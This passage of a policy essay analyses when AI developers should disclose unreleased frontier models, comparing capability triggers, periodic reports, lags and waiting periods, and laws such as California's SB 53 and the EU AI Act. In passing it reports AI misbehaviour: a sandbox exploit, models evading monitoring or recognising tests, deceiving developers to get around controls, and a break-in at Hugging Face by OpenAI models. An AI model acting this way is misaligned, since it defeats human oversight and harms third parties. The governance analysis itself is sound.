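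Kaplan would supplement loss with three other measures: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. It also seems sensible for disclosure rules to use more than one measure. Loss is available first, so it is a good reason to require early testing, but the results of those tests are a better reason to inform the public.

### If the developer doesn't test

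Under Ball and Kokotajlo's wording, the duty begins when the developer *observes* a capability. A company can therefore delay disclosure by delaying the test, or avoid it by never testing. The table shows how this affects disclosure for the invented model, assuming a 30-day limit and a public release on 1 June.

| Date of the first test that could show the capability | Disclosure due | Compared with public release |
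|---|---|---|
| 1 February, when training ends | 3 March | 90 days before |
| 1 March | 31 March | 62 days before |
| 15 May | 14 June | 13 days after |
| Never | Never | No disclosure |

If the company tested in mid-May, the capability rule would lead to disclosure later than an ordinary system card would. A company could also test on time but badly, by giving the model too few attempts or no useful tools, or by testing only the version that refuses dangerous requests. Wildeford tells Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". A disclosure duty gives them another reason to judge their own results leniently.

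Companies have their own reasons to test some capabilities. A developer will quickly find out how well a new model writes code, because that determines what the model is worth. It has much less commercial reason to learn whether the model can help someone make a virus, so the commercial incentive to test is weakest for the most dangerous capabilities.

A rule-maker can reduce the incentive by setting when developers must run the tests. The rule could require them before internal use begins, and again whenever loss or another early measurement passes a set level. Outside testers can also run some of the tests. METR had a version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced it, so outside testing of unreleased models is feasible.

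The "cannot rule out" standard discourages weak tests. The developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, which is harder with a small or careless trial because the uncertainty is larger. In the trial with 40 novices per group, the model might have raised the success rate by as much as 34 percentage points, so a company facing a threshold of 30 points would have to disclose or run a better trial. If the rule instead required proof of the capability, the same company would benefit from stopping at 40 novices per group.

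In their article, Ball and Kokotajlo also call for protecting whistleblowers. Employees could then report a worrying result that managers had hidden, which makes hiding results risky for the company. They would have less to report if managers had never scheduled the test, so whistleblower protection works best alongside a duty to test.

### Capabilities that nobody has noticed

Even honest developers overlook capabilities. Fable 5's sandbox exploit, for example, was discovered only about 12 weeks after the model went on sale. A rule requiring disclosure once a developer observes a capability would not have made Anthropic disclose the exploit any earlier.

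Late discoveries of capabilities are likely to remain common, because people keep finding better prompts and tools for existing models, and some abilities appear only when the user pays for a very long run. Testing may also become less reliable. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real work.

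A capability trigger can't fix this by itself, but it does no harm, because the developer must still disclose within the time limit once it discovers the capability. Combining it with an internal-use trigger is a stronger answer, because officials then know about the model before all its capabilities have been discovered. They can ask for more tests if a similar model elsewhere turns out to have a dangerous capability.

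Developers save snapshots during training, so they can also work out afterwards when a capability appeared. If the capability only grows over time, a company with 16 snapshots can find the earliest one that has it in at most about four or five tests, by testing the middle snapshot and then repeating the process on the half where the capability first appeared. Reporting that snapshot's date along with the discovery would let outsiders see how long the company had gone without noticing, and a gap of three months calls for a quite different response from a gap of three days.

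### Setting thresholds in advance

The hardest part may be naming the capabilities in advance. Pachocki expects important new ones at a loss near 0.7 but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase).

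Ball and Kokotajlo's rule is meant to reveal novel capabilities, but it measures them only against a safety plan that the company wrote earlier. Truly novel capabilities are the ones such a plan is least likely to include. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework had no threshold for mathematics, so a model could have started to solve famous open problems without triggering disclosure under that plan.

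Thresholds for disclosure don't need to be as accurate as thresholds for halting development. A false alarm that stops a training run may set a company back months, while one that leads it to publish a notice uses some staff time and perhaps reveals a little to competitors. A rule-maker can therefore set disclosure thresholds low and accept a fair number of unnecessary reports. But they should not be so low that every minor model produces a warning, because readers would stop paying attention and a company could hide an important notice among trivial ones.

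A general capability index can cover advances that the named thresholds leave out. For example, a rule could require a report whenever a developer's best internal model scores at least five points above the best model it has already reported on. Mythos Preview, about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, would have triggered a report even if no one had tested it for hacking skills. Opus 4.7, about 3.6 points above Opus 4.6, would not have triggered one on its own. The developer could report the jump before knowing what it meant and explain the particular skills in a later report.

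## Periodic reports, fixed lags and waiting periods

A developer decides when to release a model, give it to staff and test it, so it has some control over any trigger that relies on those events. Rules can also use the calendar, which the developer doesn't control. A rule can require reports on fixed dates, whatever has happened since the last report, or disclosure within a fixed number of days after an event. It can also forbid certain uses of a new model until a set time has passed. Such a ban doesn't itself require disclosure, but it may leave time to inform outsiders before the model starts its most consequential work.

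### Reports on fixed dates

Greenblatt thinks release-triggered duties encourage rushed work, so he would rather have developers report every quarter. An unreleased model would go into the next quarterly report if it was clearly more capable than the public models and the company had used it internally for longer than a set period, whose length he leaves open. To limit the burden, he would allow an exemption for unreleased models below some absolute level of capability, as long as outsiders can trust how developers measure it.

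Anthropic (2026) proposed a slower schedule in June, in a framework of recommendations written mainly for the US federal government. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The report would include every model the developer serves to outsiders and "any substantially riskier" models it uses internally. The regular schedule is an addition to Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, which relied on safety frameworks and system cards.

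The framework also sets an unusually demanding standard for content. A reader of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone with all the company's information. The developer could still redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it would have to note what kind of material it had removed. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review that says whether the redactions were appropriate.

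The two proposals would cover different internal models because Greenblatt's is based on capability and time in use, while Anthropic's is based on risk. A helpful-only variant of a public model is riskier than the product but no more capable, so it would probably count under Anthropic's wording but not under Greenblatt's. However, Anthropic's framework doesn't define "substantially riskier", and the developer would make that judgement itself.

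Another weakness in Anthropic's wording is that it covers models the developer "deploys internally", which could mean only those in use when the company writes the report. A model that staff started using in September and replaced in January would then appear in neither the August report nor the February one. A rule-maker could easily fix this by covering every model the company has used since its previous report.

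With periodic reports, nobody has to establish the day on which internal use began, and anyone can see when a report is late. The timing also doesn't reveal whether a developer has a stronger model, because a report due on 30 June arrives whether or not there is anything new in it. If a developer must instead report whenever it starts using a stronger model, competitors can infer from the report's arrival that the model exists, even if the company redacts everything else.

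### How long the public waits

The price of a fixed schedule is that the public may have to wait a long time for the next report. Suppose a developer publishes every P days and needs d days to prepare each report, so a report covers the models in use up to d days before it comes out. A model that enters use just before this cut-off waits d days for disclosure, and one that enters use just after it waits almost a whole extra cycle. If models are equally likely to enter use at any point in the cycle:

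average wait = P/2 + d

longest wait = P + d

The table assumes 30 days of preparation. It converts the average wait into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent rate of 14 points a year and at twice that rate.

| Interval between reports | Average wait | Longest wait | Progress during the average wait | If progress doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 45 days | 60 days | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
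| Three months | 76 days | 121 days | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| Six months | 121 days | 213 days | 4.7 points | 9.3 points |

The average wait under Anthropic's schedule is as long as the longest wait under Greenblatt's. Monthly reports would shorten the wait further, but preparation would then make up two-thirds of the average wait.

This makes it hard for a schedule to keep up with faster progress. If the pace of progress doubles and a rule-maker still wants the average wait to represent 2.9 points, the wait has to fall from 76 days to 38. A developer that needs 30 days of preparation would then have to publish every 16 days. If it cut preparation to 15 days, it could publish every 46 days. Greenblatt and Anthropic say that reports should become more frequent if progress speeds up, but a shorter report, or one that updates only what has changed, may help as much as a shorter interval.

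Suppose quarterly reports are due on 31 March and 30 June 2027, each with a cut-off 30 days earlier, and staff start using the invented model on 8 February. A rule that covered every internal model would put it in the March report, 51 days after first use. But Greenblatt would cover only models that have been in internal use for some time. If the minimum is 30 days, the model misses the March report, because staff have used it for only 21 days by the 1 March cut-off. It first appears in the 30 June report, 142 days after staff began using it and 29 days after the public did.

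In that case the periodic report gives no early warning, and people learn about the model from its release. If the company had never released the model, the June report would be the first disclosure of it.

A minimum period of internal use adds its full length to both the average and the longest wait. With a 30-day minimum, the wait for a quarterly report averages 106 days and can reach 151. The minimum has some value because it keeps short-lived experiments out of the report, but even a 30-day minimum lengthens the average wait by 40%.

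A developer can also delay disclosure by almost a full reporting cycle by starting internal use just after a cut-off. I worry less about this because a company loses research time every day that its engineers go without the model. Companies will probably delay internal use by a few days and rarely by more.

### Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic has roughly kept to a six-month schedule for its risk reports so far. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company downgraded its February verdict in its August risk report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the August report on the 14th, which puts the two assessments between 167 and 194 days apart, depending on the day in February. This is only one interval, but on a six-month schedule the next report is due around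 mid-February 2027.

The August report included things that system cards could easily have missed. In it, Anthropic assessed the unreleased Model 2 and, according to Constantin, disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Because that was a failure in the company's operations rather than a property of a new model, no release would have been an obvious occasion to report it. But the downgraded verdict shows a drawback of infrequent reports, since a mistaken conclusion can stand for six months before the next report corrects it.

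Thirty days of preparation seems realistic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the models under assessment "July 15th models", which suggests that Anthropic needed about 30 days between its cut-off and publication.

METR's own review, which drew on a private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data, took longer. It was published on 5 November, 83 days after the report and about 16 weeks after the cut-off. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If every six-monthly report and review took this long, the average wait for a checked conclusion would be 204 days, or nearly eight points of progress at the old rate, though METR would probably get faster with practice.

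New models kept arriving in the meantime. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. From late February to late September 2026, the best internal model averaged about five points ahead of the best public one on Anthropic's index, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable. The last internal model in the series, Model 4, reached most employees in late September, about six weeks after the August report.

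Under a six-month reporting schedule, Anthropic wouldn't have to report on Model 4 until February. The public learned of the model in November only because Anthropic had given METR access and METR published the chart.

Anthropic proposed reports every six months as a starting point and wrote that they might need to be more frequent if progress accelerated. Five months later, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. By Anthropic's reasoning, a six-month interval is probably already too long.

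A voluntary schedule is also easy to change. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, contains rules on these reports, and Anthropic (2026) lists new versions of the policy that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The August report includes changes to its coverage dates among the revisions since the previous report. These changes may have been sensible, but a company that can revise the rules three times between reports can also move a deadline it would otherwise miss. It can't revise a statutory schedule, such as the one behind California's periodic summaries, in this way.

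### A fixed lag after internal use

A fixed lag starts from an event involving a particular model, so the wait doesn't depend on when in a reporting cycle the event occurs. If the rule allows 90 days from first internal use, the invented model's disclosure is due on 9 May, 23 days before its public release.

Few proposals give a specific time limit for telling the public about unreleased models. Delaney and colleagues' 14-day limit applies to reports to a regulator, and Anthropic's framework would allow 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the government. For internal models, Greenblatt thinks a delay of "a few months" is probably acceptable unless progress has sped up massively. A 90-day lag is a reasonable way to turn that into a specific number, but nobody has shown that 90 days is better than 60 or 120.

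| Lag | Due date, counted from first internal use on 8 February | Due date, counted from the capability test on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 22 February | 15 March |
| 30 days | 10 March | 31 March |
| 90 days | 9 May | 30 May |
| 180 days | 7 August | 28 August |

Only the 180-day lag ends after the public release on 1 June. A lag that long would still be useful for models that a company never releases, but it would give no advance warning of a launch like this one.

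A rule requiring disclosure within 90 days of first internal use would have set a deadline of 25 May 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already announced the model in April, so the rule would not have made any new information public.

The case for allowing a lag is that early disclosure can give away a company's plans. Greenblatt mentions that a lag gives the developer more time to work out what to disclose and makes it less likely to have to leak information about a coming release. A competitor that learns of a strong new model in February can hurry out its own product or cut its prices before June.

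That information loses value over time. If the leading US companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei thinks, a rival will soon have a similar model and learn little from the report. But delay also makes the report less useful as a warning. If hospitals and software firms hear about a dangerous capability only when a second company has reached it, they have lost most of the time they had to prepare.

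The required content of a report therefore matters as much as the time allowed for filing it. A training method may stay valuable for years, longer than any sensible lag could protect it, so the rule should let the company leave it out. A statement that a model has passed a certain capability level is much less sensitive. If the public report has to contain only that statement, the lag needs to protect little more than a launch date, and 30 days might be enough.

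As progress speeds up, a fixed lag conceals a larger gain in capability. The length that keeps the concealed gain constant is:

lag in days = 365 × permitted gain in points / points of progress per year

A rule-maker willing to let a company gain 3.5 points before it discloses can allow a lag of 91 days if the company gains 14 points a year, but only 46 days at 28 points and 23 days at 56. If the whole industry has sped up, the shorter lag need not harm companies much, because competitors reach the same capability sooner and the information loses its commercial value faster. A company that has sped up alone has more to lose from a short lag, but it is also the company outsiders most need to hear about.

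Legislators can't revise a fixed lag every time the pace of research changes, but they could combine it with a capability measurement. Disclosure would then be due after 90 days or when the developer's best internal model is five points above the last one it reported on, whichever comes first. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes 130 days, so the 90-day limit applies. At 28 points a year, it takes 65 days, so disclosure is due sooner without new legislation. A jump as large as Mythos Preview's would make disclosure due immediately.

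A lag can only usefully shrink so far. If a full risk report takes 30 days to write, a 23-day lag will produce a rushed one. The company could instead meet the shorter deadline with a brief notice that the model exists, including its main scores, and put the analysis in its next periodic report.

### Waiting periods for AI research

Amodei's five principles for legislation include a waiting period as a kind of speed limit on AI research. It aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. According to the details reproduced in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen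 the period substantially.

Anthropic's own 14-day period is an experiment. It covers only models that advance the frontier, and only research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may extend the period and has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

The wording leaves staff free to use the new model for other things, such as safety research, security or product work. It also relies on the end of training, which often has no clear date. Someone also has to decide which models count as an advance. A company that improved its models in small steps could say that no step was "significantly" better than the last, and never have to wait.

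elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, discuss more drastic versions of this idea, in which a company may do AI research only with models that are at least a certain number of months old, or no more capable than the models it had that many months ago. The AI Futures Project has suggested a lag of nine months. elifland and romeo also consider a freeze, which bars models above a fixed capability level from AI research however old they are. They rate these rules about as highly as a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, or slightly lower. Setting politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

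### How much time a waiting period buys

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress could accelerate. In the model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay ASI that long.

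The effect is small because the company continues its research during the wait with its best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose research goes 25% faster with the new model than with the old one. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 48 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by 12 days. These delays add up over many generations of models. They also grow if new models arrive more often than every 60 days, because researchers are then two or three models behind. This is presumably why the total delay is longer than the waiting period.

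Häggström's calculation was simpler. He assumed there would be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, and no progress during each wait. That gives 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37, but he still found the offer hopelessly inadequate. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei wants the longer wait to apply to everyone, and thinks even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

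Lifland gets similar results for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. The delays would be shorter if the rule applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities".

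These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the two analyses aren't independent, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 126 days and 100 or 150. The qualitative point is more reliable, since it depends only on last month's model being nearly as useful for research as this month's. After a large jump such as Mythos Preview, a wait would slow research more and hurt the company more.

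In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the waiting period from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or about 1.9 days for each extra day of waiting. If that ratio held, a year's delay would require a waiting period of about six months. The ratio may well not hold so far outside the reported range.

### Disclosure before the model builds its successor

A waiting period can be valuable for disclosure even if it causes little delay. If the company must publish an assessment before the period ends, outsiders learn about the model before the model starts work on its successor, which a periodic report or a 90-day lag can't guarantee.

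The waiting period has to match the time disclosure takes. Fourteen days would be enough for the safety case that Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive. But it is less than half the time Anthropic seems to have needed for its August report, so the company's current experiment is too short for a full public assessment. Sixty days would leave a month to write the assessment and a month for others to read it. Allowing for a review as slow as METR's would require a period of 113 days, longer than even Amodei's upper figure.

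annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, builds a small disclosure into the start of the wait. The developer files a hash with an auditor, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set number of days after that, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, it may use this version only for safety testing. The filing gives the wait a date that doesn't depend on when training ended, and the auditor can later check that the version in use is the one the company tested.

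annawang also has an answer to the problem of small steps. A family of models falls under the rule as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements therefore accumulate until they count. A developer that wrongly claims to be below the line would face a penalty, and the auditor could approve early use of one named version in an emergency, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage. Training can continue throughout. annawang decided against blocking it, partly because developers would then have a reason to set aside fewer versions for testing.

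The auditor can learn from a hash that a model exists, but not what the model can do. The rule would also need to require developers to hand over test results before the waiting period ends, and to specify whether the public gets them.

Other proposals would use release itself to inform the public. Brinton would let companies do internal research only with models they have already released. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require at least 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. If developers had to publish a system card at release, the public would then have it at least three months before that work began.

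The table shows how these rules apply to the invented model, which finishes training on 1 February and goes on sale on 1 June, assuming the developer files the hash on the day training ends.

| Proposal | Start of the wait | Length | Earliest date for work on a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | End of training | 14 days | 15 February |
| annawang | Hash filed with an auditor | 10 to 90 days | 11 February to 2 May |
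| Amodei | End of training | 60 to 90 days | 2 April to 2 May |
| Brinton | Public release | None | 1 June |
| Patel | Public release | 90 days | 30 August |

Patel's rule reverses the usual incentive to keep a model private, because each month a company delayed the launch would be a month it couldn't use the model for research. He expects that without such a rule the leading companies will stop releasing anything close to their best models. Launching a product takes a lot of work that doesn't help research, and they may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

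One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model whose alignment and monitoring are too weak for public release is much too dangerous to use for building the next generation. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarizes this as taking the lower-stakes risk first. The reply is more convincing for models that might pursue their own goals than for misuse, since a company can vet a few thousand employees but not millions of customers. For example, the risk of cyberattacks kept Mythos Preview off general sale, but that risk has little bearing on whether Anthropic's engineers could safely use the model to write training code.

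Patel's rule allows for this to some extent. A company could release a restricted version, as Anthropic did with Fable, and then use the unrestricted one for research. He suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that rivals couldn't use them to catch up. But users then couldn't see for themselves how good the model was at that research, which is what the rule is about, and would have to rely on the system card. If so, it would be simpler to start the waiting period when the company publishes an assessment of the unrestricted model, and leave the decision about release to other rules. During a pause on releases like Anthropic's, a company could then still use its new models for research once it had disclosed them and waited.

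Rules that cover only AI research would not warn outsiders before other kinds of internal use, including everyday tasks like those in which Mythos Preview misbehaved. annawang's version comes closest to providing that warning because it blocks everything except safety testing, but it would also make a developer lose the most working time.

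## What current laws require, and when

No law in force clearly requires a developer to tell the public about a model that only its own staff use. Three American states and the European Union have disclosure rules for frontier models, but these cover unreleased models mainly through confidential reports to officials, and developers have some control over when they submit those reports.

### California

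The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first American law on frontier AI safety. The law covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting pretraining, reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

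A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under that definition, Google could not have postponed its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model a preview. Anthropic's partner programme for Claude Mythos Preview also counts as deployment, although the model wasn't on general sale. If Mythos Preview was above the computing threshold, the law required Anthropic to publish a report by 7 April 2026, so its system card wasn't purely voluntary.

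In the report, every frontier developer has to list basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum level of detail, so a short report like Google's six-page model card might well be enough.

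Large developers must also publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could therefore raise a capability threshold just before a model reached it, and the public might not find out for a month.

The main provision for unreleased models requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing, and the law doesn't require the office to agree. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

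The word "any" means that the developer must summarise the assessments it has made, but this provision doesn't require it to make one each quarter or whenever staff get a new model. The timing of assessments depends on the developer's own framework. The law penalises violations of that framework by up to $1 million each, though a framework is hard to violate if its terms are vague.

The law also covers accidents. A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This applies to internal models too, but the definition is narrow. An incident qualifies if:

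- a theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights leads to death or injury
- a loss of control over a model does so
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

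The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 probably didn't meet this definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The break-in would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

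### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's definitions and duties, including the transparency report at deployment, but applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

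Two of its timing rules are stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Summaries on internal use are due every three months, as in California, but a developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of the responsible office within the Department of Financial Services. The shorter incident deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because New York uses the same narrow definition of an incident.

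New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's name, offices, main owners and contact people, and the company renews it every two years or when those details change. A company that has already filed can therefore train a much stronger model without telling the office anything new. However, the office can consider further reporting or publication requirements under its rulemaking power, so New York might be able to make internal use a trigger for disclosure without a new law.

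The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day as New York's law. It has the same 72-hour limit and three-month summaries, which go to the state's emergency management agency. It also requires a disclosure statement, which companies must renew every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits don't start until 1 January 2028. The Act gives no later date for transparency reports, so they apparently start in 2027. For a year, companies will therefore have to submit summaries of assessments under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though those covered by California's law will already have one.

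Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states. This seems right for public releases. For internal models, it means three state agencies will hold similar confidential summaries that the public will not see.

### Models below the computing threshold

All three states define a frontier model by the same figure of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computation than that to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had not left out that part of the total. The state laws therefore don't cover those models, regardless of their capabilities.

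The largest models may still be covered. A commenter replying to backslashN points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. Anthropic published a system card for Opus 4.7, which was briefly the best Claude on general sale. If the guess is right, California couldn't have penalised the company for publishing nothing about that model.

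Legislators have good reason to use training computation as a first filter, because developers can estimate it before training starts but can only forecast capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds to identify models that warrant notification and closer evaluation. It also recommends updating the thresholds and adding other measures as the technology changes.

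California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on capability would make both harder. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would be simpler, and it wouldn't burden start-ups much, since the duties to assess and report catastrophic risk apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature would still have to adopt the change.

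### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2028.

Article 52 of the Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so they usually know by the time training starts whether the model will meet the threshold. This makes the notice one of the earliest that any current law requires, and it concerns a particular model. The provider must show that the model meets the threshold, which requires estimating the training computation but not assessing what the model can do.

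The model report is more informative. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories must use this report to describe the model's capabilities, evaluation results and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office. The public receives at most a summary. The report is due when the company places the model on the market, but the company can take up to 15 more working days if it provides an interim report and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

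Kwon and Casper note that the Code also requires companies to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. Reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Code expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so it fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's law does.

### Does the AI Act cover internal models?

It is arguable either way whether these duties apply to a model that only the developer's staff use. The Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, which are products or tools built on models. A system comes under the Act when a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". But for general-purpose models, the scope provision mentions only placing on the market.

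Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which says that a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually use a model with an interface, tools and access to the company's code, which together make a system. On this reading, most models in real internal use would be covered.

The same recital also supports a narrower reading. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and states that the obligations should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that using a model to write training code counts as research and development. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should *always* be subject to the relevant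 obligations, which makes the exception for internal processes hard to rely on for frontier models.

Kwon and Casper think the Act's separate exemption for scientific research wouldn't cover using AI to speed up commercial model development, because that work is aimed at products. This seems the better reading of the Act's purpose. But recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties by themselves, and these boundaries remain untested.

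If internal use counts as placing on the market, the model report is due when staff get the model, which could be months before release. Otherwise it is due at release, or never if the model isn't released. Kwon and Casper seem to expect that internal use won't trigger the report in practice, since they write that regulators mainly receive a general safety framework for internal-only systems. Geography also limits the broad reading, since an American company whose staff use a model only in California hasn't clearly put anything into service in the EU.

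### American federal rules and proposals

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule that applied before training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the government to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The companies had to describe planned and current training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. They reported to the government, and the timing did not depend on a model's release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the proposal was final.

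Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. That is far more than any state requires, but the bill sets no deadline for announcing a new model. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without taking part in the programme, and it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could keep a powerful model in-house for years, in breach of the duty to participate, possibly without anyone noticing. The bill was still a proposal when they published their study in January 2026.

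Another draft bill was circulating in Congress in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports how the investor David Sacks, who opposes the bill, describes it. He says that Anthropic wrote it, that it treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that the number of models above that threshold will keep growing, but a revenue threshold like California's would exclude small companies.

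The White House has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An audit could examine a model long before its release, but outsiders learn the result only if someone publishes it, and a voluntary accord sets no legally enforceable deadline for doing so. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

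### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (California, New York, Illinois) | Third parties get the model for use | By deployment | Public | Not covered |
| Internal-use summary (California) | Calendar | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Covered |
| Internal-use summary (New York, Illinois) | Calendar | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | State agency | Covered |
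| Incident report (California) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Covered |
| Incident report (New York, Illinois) | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | State agency, and in Illinois also the attorney general | Covered |
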